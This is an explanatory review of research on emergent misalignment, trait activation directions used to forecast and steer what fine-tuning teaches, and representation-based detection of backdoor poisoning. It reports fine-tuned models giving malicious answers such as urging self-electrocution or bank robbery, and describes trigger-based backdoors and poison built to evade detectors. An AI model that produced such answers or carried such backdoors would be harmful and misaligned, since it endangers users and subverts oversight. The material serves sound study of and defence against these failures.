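# Using internal activation directions to predict and control what fine-tuning teaches a language model

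## Fine-tuning, activation directions and unintended lessons

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of chosen examples, usually to teach it a task or a manner of answering. Sometimes the model learns much more than the examples cover. Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an unrequested security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make quick cash and argued for the eradication of humanity.

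Betley and colleagues gave the name emergent misalignment to broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that training on secure code did not produce it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues trained on the same vulnerable code presented as material for a security course. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the misalignment. The two vulnerable-code datasets contain nearly the same text, but they differ in what they imply about the intentions of whoever is answering.

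That contrast does not always reproduce. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, on both datasets, the runs on insecure code gave 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the runs on teaching material gave 4.5 to 8.0%, which is, if anything, the opposite of the expected result. Nadaf attributes this to a measurement too coarse for such small effects. The broader phenomenon is better established. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it on GPT-4o with insecure code and then with wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. When they asked a model trained only on bad advice about car maintenance for ten quick ways to get money, its first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

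*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* mentions a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict this result. If people can't tell from the training data what a model will learn from it, the model's internal activity might be a better guide. That is the hope behind the methods below, which all use directions in a model's activations.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model computes, for any stretch of text, a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The numbers that fix this computation are its weights, and training means adjusting them. In supervised fine-tuning each example is a prompt *x* with a finished answer *y*, and the training procedure lowers the loss

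L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives each token of the answer a high probability. Domingues and colleagues, for instance, count only the tokens of the assistant's answer and leave the prompt out of the sum. Nothing in this formula specifies *how* the answer should become likely. A model can lower its loss on insecure code by learning to write security holes, or by becoming the sort of assistant that harms its users, of which security holes are one instance.

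Each example in preference training has one prompt and two answers, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used form, measures both probabilities against a frozen copy of the starting model. The model therefore learns from how the two answers differ. If both are polite and the preferred one flatters more, the model mostly learns to flatter.

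A separate choice is which weights may move. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them, and this is what Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + s · BA,

where *B* has only *r* columns, *A* has only *r* rows, and *s* is a fixed scale. The number *r* is the rank. A square matrix 5,120 numbers wide has about 26 million entries, while a rank-32 addition to it has about 330,000 trainable numbers, a little over 1%. That makes LoRA cheap, and the addition (an adapter) can be stored separately and taken off again.

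Fine-tuning can teach a broad lesson even when it trains few parameters. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work that produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter. The adapter's location may matter, though. Across thirteen harmful datasets, their own LoRA training barely changed the misalignment rate of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which went from 13.5% to 13.7%. They suspect that the model's architecture explains this, since the adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. A model that seems immune under one training method may therefore still become misaligned if different weights are trained.

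### Directions, projection and steering

Activations are the numbers a model computes for each token it processes, using weights that stay fixed once training ends. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the vector has 5,120 numbers and passes through 48 layers.

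A direction is a vector of length one in this space. Researchers have found that, for some behaviours, a few directions account for much of the variation. Wang and colleagues cite refusing requests and producing toxic text as examples. A direction that tracks a behaviour in this way is a trait direction. Researchers usually get one by comparing activations on text with and without the trait, or by picking it from a learned dictionary of directions.

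For example, suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and the direction for malice were v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Suppose also that a token's activation were h = (2, 1).

- Its projection, the length of the activation along the direction, is the dot product h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.
- Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs. With a strength of 3, h + 3v = (3.8, 3.4), and the projection is now 5.
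- Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction. Here h − 2v = (0.8, −0.6), and the projection is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

Steering and ablation change only the component of *h* along *v*. Neither changes the model's weights, and the later layers run as usual on the modified vector.

In practice, steering requires choosing a layer, the tokens to modify and a strength. Wang and colleagues add the vector at every token in the middle layer of GPT-4o, and they limit the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent. A limit is necessary because any vector makes the text incoherent if it is added with enough strength.

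In the two-dimensional toy space, a random direction often points roughly along *v*, but in a real space of 5,120 dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine is typically about 0.014 in magnitude. An experimenter can therefore add a random vector of the same length as the trait vector, disturbing the activations by the same amount while barely changing them along the trait direction.

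### How a judge model scores misalignment

Most of the evidence in this field consists of misalignment rates. To measure one, researchers give the fine-tuned model open-ended prompts ("hey I feel bored", or a question about what it would do as ruler of the world) and sample many answers to each. A second model, the judge, is given each prompt and answer and scores the answer from 0 to 100 on alignment with human values and on coherence. Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and their convention counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence.

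The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from being counted as misaligned, but the misalignment rate can then depend on whether it is calculated over all answers or only coherent ones. Nadaf steered a model that had not been fine-tuned towards a reckless persona at increasing strengths, and the rate over all answers rose from zero to 45.4%. At the next strength, that rate fell to 5.4% because most answers had become incoherent. Only 4.7% were still coherent, and 87% of those were misaligned.

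Other small choices in the procedure also change the number. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored existing model answers under different rules. Their results appear below with two comparisons from Nadaf, the first of which repeats figures from Betley and colleagues.

| What differs | Misalignment rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 8 selected questions, or 48 pre-registered ones | 20% or 6% | Nadaf |
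| Whether an alignment score of exactly 30 counts as misaligned | 42.0% or 26.9% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Choice of judge model, together with the rule for boundary scores | from 3.7% to 12.9% | Gupta and colleagues |
| Averaging by question or by answer, with answers close to the training topic left out or kept | 45.4%, 50.4% or 58.3% | Nadaf |

Only the first row involves different answers. The other three differ only in how the same answers are scored or counted. The treatment of a score of exactly 30 matters because judges use only a few points on the scale. Nadaf's judge gave only ten distinct alignment scores across 2,100 answers, all multiples of five, and more than four fifths of the answers got either a 20 or a 30. Gupta and colleagues largely avoid this problem by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. This gave 32.7% in the same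 case, whichever way they treated the boundary.

Studies with the same thresholds may still give the judge different instructions. The standard prompt includes a warning that the model under test might be harmful to humans and an instruction not to miss any harmful cases. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) keeps the cut-offs at 30 and 50 but uses a much shorter prompt containing only a request for a rating. Wang and colleagues use an entirely different procedure, with 44 questions and a stricter scale from 1 to 5. They count answers rated 4 or 5 and draw a new answer whenever one is incoherent, off-topic, absurd or a refusal, so their percentages can't sensibly be compared with those from other studies.

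*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) examines answers that a standard judge had marked as misaligned after models were trained on ordinary datasets. Many did not fit the idea of emergent misalignment. A model trained on fiction answered a serious question about scuba diving in a rambling literary style, and another gave dangerous advice about an electrical outlet, apparently because it didn't know better. Harmless data can also push the misalignment rate above zero. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 5,000 exchanges about unpopular tastes in art and music, and the judge marked 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) as misaligned. A rate of 5% after training on harmful data therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate after training on harmless data.

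Even a well-measured rate of misbehaviour doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour make it up. Domingues and colleagues scored 104 combinations of model and dataset on eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. The usual eight-question rate tracked the overall size of the change quite well (a rank correlation of 0.84). But when two fine-tuned models had identical rates, their largest gap on any single behaviour was typically 0.28, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible shift. That is about four times the gap that resampling the test items would produce. The eight models fine-tuned on insecure code, the original dataset, averaged a rate of zero, while discrimination rose by 0.18.

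The rates are still useful for comparisons within a single study that uses one judge and one set of questions. These comparisons hold up much better than the absolute rates do. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) recomputed the results of 75 training runs with the alignment threshold at five values from 20 to 40. The average fall in misalignment grew from 1.6 to 6.7 percentage points, but at every threshold at least 96% of the runs moved in the same direction.

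### Three uses of a direction, and what each has to show

A trait direction can serve before, after or during fine-tuning.

- Before training, researchers project the training answers onto the direction and use the result to forecast which datasets, or which single examples, will push the model towards the trait.
- After training, they run the same prompts through the old and the new model and look for the directions along which the activations moved.
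- During training, they intervene: they remove the direction from the activations, penalise movement along it, or add it on purpose and switch it off when training ends.

A forecast has to work on datasets that were not used to choose the direction, the layer or the cut-off. The hard cases are pairs like insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material, because a score that only detects bad content would flag both. Nadaf tried a score of this general kind on the model before fine-tuning, and it failed to rank risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, the two datasets that cause the most broad misalignment, above the teaching material.

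A direction that moved after training may be correlated with the behaviour without causing it. Gupta and colleagues tested two published activation-based deception detectors on honest text that resembled deception. The detectors flagged between 87% and 100% of the sarcastic remarks, the answers in a game of "wrong answers only" and the lines an actor recites in rehearsal. They seem to have tracked falsehood or role-play more than intent to deceive. Showing that a direction causes a behaviour requires an intervention. Steering towards the direction should produce the behaviour in the original model, and steering away from it should reduce the behaviour in the fine-tuned one. The intervention should also change that behaviour more than it changes similar behaviours.

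Interventions need a matched random control, which is the same operation performed with a random direction of equal length or a random subspace of equal rank. Without one, a drop in misalignment might be an effect that any disturbance to the model would produce. When Nadaf removed a persona subspace from the activations throughout training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left them at 27.5%. However, the two removals were not matched on how much of the activation they took away.

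An intervention must also preserve what the fine-tuning was meant to teach, because one that stops all learning will stop the bad lessons too. In Nadaf's experiment, the share of answers that still showed the narrow trained behaviour fell from 90% to zero. It is unclear whether the method removed a specific harmful disposition or made every answer look better to the judge, because the trained behaviour was itself bad advice and the same alignment score decided both outcomes. Separate ability tests can help show whether a model has lost other abilities. Domingues and colleagues measure science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following alongside misalignment, and flag any model that loses more than five percentage points on average while its misalignment rises. Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest misalignment shift in their study, lost 6.7 points.

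## How a trait direction is found and checked

Researchers find trait directions in three main ways. One is to subtract the average activation on responses without the trait from the average on responses with it. Another is to search for the trait in a dictionary of directions learned by a second network. The third is to keep the text fixed and change only the description of who wrote it. All three methods produce a direction even if the model doesn't represent the trait, because any two sets of activations differ somehow. Researchers therefore have to check that the direction affects the behaviour in question.

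### Difference of means

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 and called the resulting direction a persona vector. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) restate the method and apply it to malice in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. Their procedure has four steps.

1. The model answers each of a set of questions under two system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation). One begins "You are an evil assistant" and continues with one of five more detailed instructions. The other is "You are a helpful assistant".
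2. A judge model scores both answers for malice from 0 to 100. The researchers keep the pair only if the "evil" answer scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50.
3. They run the kept answers through the model, record the residual stream at every layer, and average it over the tokens of each answer, leaving out the prompt.
4. At each layer they subtract one mean from the other:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻,

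where h̄⁺ is the mean over the answers that show the trait and h̄⁻ the mean over the others. If the two means in the earlier two-dimensional example were (3.2, 4.6) and (2, 3), the difference would be (1.2, 1.6). Its length is 2, and dividing by that length gives the malice direction (0.6, 0.8).

The filter is necessary because models often don't do what the prompt asks. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied the recipe to base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. They described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind and had the model continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". With this format, 72% of the pairs passed their filter, which also required a coherence score of at least 50. When they presented Alex through short dialogues instead, only 14% passed.

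The choice of contrast matters too. Grant and colleagues compare malicious answers with those of an ordinary helpful assistant, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues compare them with those of an explicitly kind character. When the contrast is an ordinary assistant, the vector may also include whatever separates playing any character from answering normally. In both versions, the two sets of answers contain different words. Averaging over many questions cancels the differences in topic, but a feature that always accompanies malice in the sample, such as a blunt tone, stays in the vector.

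### Latents of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, doesn't require anyone to name the trait in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. The encoder computes how active latent *i* is on an activation *h*:

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · (h − b) + cᵢ),

where the vector *eᵢ*, the offset *cᵢ* and the shared vector *b* are all learned. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that are not at zero:

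ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ.

The number *zᵢ* is the latent's activation, and the unit vector *dᵢ* is its decoder direction. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the size of the *zᵢ*, which pushes most of them to zero. Instead of using a penalty, some versions keep only a fixed number of the largest *zᵢ*.

For example, suppose b = 0 and the dictionary contains d₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₂ = (0.8, −0.6). The activation (2, 1) from the earlier example equals 2d₁ + 1d₂, so a perfect encoder would return 2 for the first latent, 1 for the second and 0 for all others. A real dictionary usually has many more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular.

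Researchers interpret a latent by reading the passages that activate it most. If these are mostly lines spoken by villains, researchers can steer the model with the latent's decoder direction, *dᵢ*, and use the latent's activation to measure the villainous trait. The activation is not quite a projection onto *dᵢ*, because the encoder has its own weights and a threshold.

The hard part is finding the few relevant latents among thousands or millions. Wang and colleagues found them by comparing GPT-4o's latent activations before and after fine-tuning, so their search needed a model that was already misaligned. The dictionary may also split one trait among several latents or have no latent for it.

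### Contrastive teacher forcing

Nadaf removes the difference in wording that affects persona vectors. Teacher forcing means running a model over a fixed text instead of letting it write its own. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct first answers a question under a neutral system prompt. It then processes that same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a writer who gives dangerously reckless guidance and once after a prompt describing a carefully cautious one. A program checks that the answer's tokens are identical in both runs. For each answer and layer, the result is

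δ = h̄(reckless) − h̄(careful),

with both means taken over the tokens of the answer.

Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, sport and code, with 12 questions in each domain and a different pair of descriptions for each question. Across 24 middle and later layers, this gave 288 difference vectors per domain. The next step reduces them to the few directions they mostly share, called the top singular vectors. The first of these is the unit vector *u* for which

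Σ (δ · u)²

over all 288 vectors is largest. The second is the best choice perpendicular to the first, and so on. Nadaf kept four, which span a four-dimensional subspace for each domain, and then combined the four subspaces in the same way into an eight-dimensional shared core.

Because the answer text is the same under both system prompts, δ can't reflect differences in what the answer contains. It can still reflect other differences between the prompts, including their length, which Nadaf recorded but did not fully equalise. Using fixed text also means that δ shows only that a description of a reckless writer changes the model's activations, not that the model would act on that description. Persona vectors, by contrast, come from answers in which the model behaved maliciously.

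### Doses, layers and controls

The usual check is steering at several strengths. A single successful dose could be luck, but a trait that grows steadily as the dose rises is much harder to explain away. Moskvoretskii and colleagues add the vector as

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖,

where μ is the average length of the activations at that layer in the model they are steering. With c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. They scale it this way because activation lengths change a lot during pretraining, so a fixed vector would be a large push at one checkpoint and a small one at another. Grant and colleagues multiply the raw difference of means instead, so a strength of 2 in their work can't be compared with a *c* of 2.

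Steering tests also need a minimum coherence score. In one steered continuation from Moskvoretskii and colleagues, Alex advises someone to kill people, and then the text drifts into an unrelated story about a released prisoner. The judge gave it 91 for malice and 19 for coherence. Even at steering strengths chosen to preserve coherence, their steered answers had average coherence scores between 56 and 72 out of 100, depending on how they extracted the vector.

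Researchers also have to choose a layer. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested five or more layers at six strengths and found that layer 20 most often worked best in Qwen3-8B, and layer 15 in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The Qwen3-8B sweep took 9.6 hours per trait on one high-end GPU. Trying 30 combinations and reporting the best one makes a vector look better than it is, unless the final test uses new questions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fixing the layer and strength for each trait and testing on 20 neutral questions that they did not use for extraction.

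They also ran two kinds of control. The first added a random direction at the same strength. The second used a vector computed from the same answers as the real one, but with each answer's label, "trait" or "opposite", swapped with probability one half before computing the difference. This shuffled vector is the stricter control because it is built from the same activations and loses only the connection to the trait. Across four traits and five checkpoints, both controls had effects near zero, while the real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times larger. For sycophancy, the controls mostly lowered the score. In Nadaf's steering experiment, where the persona subspace produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, a random vector of equal length produced none at any of the same strengths.

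Checking that a vector is specific to its trait requires comparing it with vectors for other traits, because random controls don't show this. When Grant and colleagues added vectors during fine-tuning, their "evil" vector reduced how much sycophancy the model learned, but their sycophancy vector had little effect on how much malice it learned.

### Directions that exist before fine-tuning

A direction can only help to forecast fine-tuning if the starting model already has it. The most direct evidence on when such directions form comes from OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining, the initial phase when a model learns to predict ordinary text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for malice, sycophancy, rudeness and humour at 17 of these checkpoints. The earliest usable vectors came after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13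 billion of 6 trillion tokens. The directions may form even earlier, but before that point the model couldn't write coherent text that showed the trait, so there were no examples whose activations could be averaged. The malice vector had close to its full steering effect almost at once, while the humour vector could barely steer the model even by the end of pretraining.

Vectors from these early checkpoints could still steer the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which had since gone through three further stages of training, on instructions, preferences and verifiable tasks. The cosine similarity between the earliest vector and the one from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, though this is far above chance in a space of this size. Vectors from later checkpoints generally steered the finished model better. Preference training reduced the effect of the malice and sycophancy vectors more than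 the other two stages did.

The random and shuffled controls covered steering of the pretraining checkpoints but not of the finished model, so the evidence for the finished model is weaker. The overall pattern held in a second model, Apertus-8B, but malice vectors taken before it had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished chat version. This exception is important because malice is the trait that matters most for emergent misalignment. It seems safe to conclude that pretraining alone can produce usable trait directions, but not that an early vector will work in every finished model.

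Nadaf's evidence concerns a different question, which is whether unrelated subjects share the same direction. If a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer looked completely different inside the model, it would be hard to see why training on one should produce the other. Nadaf compared the subspaces for each pair of domains using

overlap = (1/k) Σᵢ cos² θᵢ,

where *k* is the number of dimensions and the θᵢ are the angles between the two subspaces. The overlap is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078. The persona subspaces averaged 0.513, which is 657 times as much. The six pairs ranged from 0.479 for medicine and code to 0.545 for finance and sport, so the average doesn't depend on one unusually similar pair.

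Subspaces for traits other than personas also overlap far more than chance, so the figure of 657 is less impressive than it sounds. Nadaf also extracted subspaces for writing style, using contrasts such as formal against casual, and for topic. Their overlaps across domains were 0.801 for style and 0.455 for topic, about 1,025 and 580 times the same random baseline. Almost any consistent contrast between prompts would probably beat random subspaces by a wide margin. The persona result does show that the model represents a reckless author in a partly similar way across four subjects, including code, but it doesn't show that this similarity is specific to personas.

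### How specific the directions are

Nadaf tested whether the persona core only reflects writing style, since a reckless adviser might write differently from a careful one. The overlap between the eight-dimensional persona core and a style core of the same size was 0.182, roughly what one would see if they shared one and a half of their eight dimensions. This is well below the limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set in advance, but over a hundred times what random subspaces would give. The persona core therefore has a real stylistic component but is mostly something other than style. Its overlap with the topic core was 0.097.

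The extracted persona structure is more closely related to the assistant direction, which earlier work describes as tracking how far a model is in its usual role of helpful assistant. Nadaf found a mean cosine of 0.565 between the two across three layers, an angle of about 56 degrees. Pushing the model along the persona structure may therefore partly push it out of its assistant role, whatever role it takes up instead. Nadaf later removed the shared part and still prevented misalignment in a training experiment, which suggests that the structure's effect doesn't depend on the overlap.

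The overlap also doesn't show where the structure came from. Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already had assistant training, and that training might have created or sharpened it. The OLMo results make it plausible that the structure came from pretraining, but they are from a different model with a different training recipe.

A single trait has no unique direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted malice vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories, and the cosines between them were all below 0.5. Each vector still raised malice scores in the other formats, although the dialogue vector's effect on stories was not statistically significant. The vectors also differed in the kind of malice they produced. In OLMo-3-7B, steering with the dialogue vector rarely produced sadism, meaning harm done for pleasure. Changing the judge model made much less difference,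 with cosines of at least 0.93 between vectors for the same trait. A projection onto a malice direction therefore depends heavily on which prompts the researchers used to extract it.

### Traits that resist steering

Most work on persona vectors covers a handful of traits, usually including malice, sycophancy and hallucination. Zeng and colleagues tested 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and sorted them by their average score without steering and their average gain at the highest steering strength. They call a trait *natural* if it starts at 70 or above out of 100 and gains at most 10 points, and *steerable* if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. A trait is *intractable* if it starts below 70 and hardly changes, or if the extraction method fails to produce a vector.

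| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General character and style | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, malice not counted |
| Primary-school teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Work as an agent | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or unwanted behaviour. In Qwen3-8B, the scores for hyperbole, rudeness and hallucination each rose by about 40 points. All nine agentic traits, including ethical conduct and resourcefulness, were natural in both models. This result is partly due to the scale, because a trait that already scores 90 has almost no room to rise. A better test for such traits is to steer away from them and see whether the score falls, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically. Their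 audit therefore can't confirm that the vectors for these good defaults work, which matters to anyone who wants to know whether fine-tuning will erode them.

The labels are rough in other ways. Changing the required gain to 5 or 15 points relabels up to 10 traits per model. The tests used no random controls, and the judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under study.

Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B with two vectors at once, for all 171 pairs of the general traits. In 40 pairs, including malice and sarcasm, both traits scored more than 20 points below the level they had reached alone. All the traits in these pairs were steerable. Both vectors were applied at full strength, so some of these failures may have occurred simply because the combined steering was too strong. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the effects of two trait directions add up, even when each direction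 works well alone.

The recipe failed most clearly for malice in gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to write any malicious answers when the system prompt called it evil, so there was nothing to subtract from. Zeng and colleagues instead got a vector from a publicly available version of the model fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original. The average malice score reached 61.6 at the best layer and strength. The standard deviation was 44, close to the maximum possible for that average, so most answers must have been either very malicious or hardly malicious. When the model still refused, it usually changed course during its written reasoning, before answering.

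A model that refuses to show a trait can therefore still have a direction that produces it. But finding the direction this way required a related, less safe model, which someone forecasting the effects of a new fine-tune may not have.

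## Early detection experiments: finding planted examples by their representations

Someone has to suspect malice and collect text that shows it before they can look for it along a trait direction. Two screening methods from 2018 avoid both steps by searching the training data for a small group of examples that a network represents differently from the rest, whatever those examples might teach.

Researchers developed these early methods to protect image classifiers, which are networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An attacker can poison the training data by adding a few pictures that have a small mark, called the trigger, and the wrong label. The hidden rule that the network learns from them is called a backdoor. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier demonstration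 in which stop signs with a sticker were labelled as speed limits. The trained network still recognised ordinary stop signs but classified those with the sticker as speed limits. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal a backdoor because the test pictures don't contain the trigger.

### Spectral signatures

The method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) starts with a network already trained on the suspect data.

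1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
2. For each label, run the training images through the network and record each one's activation vector *rᵢ* at a late layer. Subtract the average r̄ for that label.
3. Find the top singular vector *v* of these centred vectors, which is the direction along which the images vary most.
4. Give each image the score sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², its squared projection.
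5. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch.

The owner has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every label. With a limit of 250, each label loses 375 images, even if only one label contains poison.

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this works. Let a share ε of the images with some label be poisoned, with ε below one half. Let μ_D and μ_W be the mean activations of the clean and poisoned images, and let neither group have a variance above σ² in any direction. If

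‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then there is a cut-off for the size of the projection such that less than a share ε of the clean images lie above it and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones lie below it.

The reason is in how the variance of a mixture adds up. Write Δ for μ_D − μ_W. Along any unit vector *u*, the variance of all the images together is

(1 − ε) · (clean variance) + ε · (poisoned variance) + ε(1 − ε)(Δ · u)².

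The first two terms come from the spread within each group and add up to at most σ². The third comes from the gap between the groups. It shrinks in proportion to ε but grows with the square of the gap, so a small group that is far enough away can still determine which direction has the most variance.

For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 images with the same label are poisoned. The clean and poisoned groups each have a variance of 1 in every direction, and their means lie 12 apart along the first axis. The condition requires a squared gap of at least 6/0.05 = 120, which 12² = 144 satisfies. The variance of all the images together is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 144 = 7.84 along the first axis and 1 along every other axis, so *v* is the first axis. The overall mean lies 0.6 from the clean mean and 11.4 from the poisoned mean. An image at the clean mean therefore scores 0.6² = 0.36, while one at the poisoned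 mean scores 11.4² ≈ 130. A clean image three standard deviations from the clean mean, on the side away from the poisoned images, scores only about 13.

The same example shows two ways the method can fail. With only 10 poisoned images, the required gap rises from about 11 to 24.5. If lighting gave the images a variance of 10 along the second axis, *v* would point along that axis instead, and the method would discard oddly lit pictures.

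Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They took images from one class, such as aeroplanes, added a small coloured mark, labelled them as another class, such as birds, and added 250 or 500 of them to the training set. Before removal, most of the networks misclassified around 90% or more of the marked test images. In most runs, one round of removal left few or none of the planted images in the training set. The retrained networks misclassified marked images about as rarely as a network trained on clean data, and their accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92 and 93%.

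The method did worst where the backdoor was weak. In one run with 250 marked aeroplane images, the trigger worked only 74% of the time, and 57 of the poisoned images remained after the removal step. This would make sense if the network separates the two groups because it relies on the trigger. The same procedure failed on raw pixels, so the separation seems to come from training.

Natural variation within a class didn't stop the method from working in one test. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets and planted marked cars in it, and the method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs they report. But in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), where the paper appeared, a referee objected that the tests didn't check whether harmless outliers would fool the algorithm.

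### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues also train a network on the suspect data first, but they split each class into two groups instead of scoring images along one direction. They record the activations of the last hidden layer and reduce them to ten numbers per example with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources of variation. They then split the examples using k-means with two clusters. This algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

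K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so Chen, Carvalho and colleagues propose three tests for whether one of them is poison.

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tend to split fairly evenly, while a poisoned class splits into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer the points are to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score means that two clusters describe the class well.
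- **Retraining.** A new network, trained without the suspect cluster, classifies the examples in it. The score is the number that receive their given label divided by the number that receive the most common other label. Below 1, the cluster counts as poisoned.

They compared the tests on ten classes, each in a clean and a poisoned version.

| Test | Clean classes | Poisoned classes |
|---|---|---|
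| Share of the class in the smaller cluster | 30 to 47% | 9 to 29% |
| Silhouette score | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Retraining score | 3.5 to 315.5 | 0 to 0.13 |

Only the retraining test separates poisoned classes from clean ones by a comfortable margin, and it takes the most computation. The other two tests worked worst on a varied group of warning signs in which 30% of the images were poisoned. The group's silhouette score was 0.09 with or without poison, and its smaller cluster held 29% of the images, almost the same share as in some clean classes.

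The clusters matched the poison almost perfectly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues inverted a few pixels in a corner of some images and labelled each altered digit as the next one up. With 10% poison, the method reached an F1 score of 99.96%. F1 combines recall, the share of poisoned examples found, with precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels at 10% gave an F1 of only 15.8%. The method's results at 15% and 33% poison were nearly identical to those at 10%. On photographs of traffic signs, with a note stuck on the stop signs, the method made no errors at 15% or 33% poison. Detection couldn't be tested at 10% or less because the model didn't learn the backdoor.

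A third dataset consisted of film reviews, which are closer to language-model training data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues added the word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. At a 10% poisoning rate, clustering again made no errors. The most frequent words in the smaller cluster included the trigger word, as well as "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews.

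They suggest that the clusters separate because the network still detects stop-sign features in a poisoned stop sign. It needs those features to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs, but it doesn't need to distinguish two ordinary speed-limit signs. The method still worked when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class, which supports this explanation. The argument depends on the poison coming from a class that the network has learned to recognise, and a model that writes text has no such classes.

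### The separation assumption

Both methods assume that poisoned and clean examples with the same label form separate groups in the network's activations. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) calls this the latent separability assumption. It attributes the separation to a trigger signal so strong that it overwhelms the input's other features.

The assumption doesn't always hold. Later attackers designed poison to remove the separation. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers may separate poorly even when the poison isn't designed this way. *FLARE* (2024), which proposes a different defence, compared shallow, middle and deep layers and found none that consistently separated poisoned from clean images across attacks. A screen that uses only one layer can therefore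 miss poison that is visible in another.

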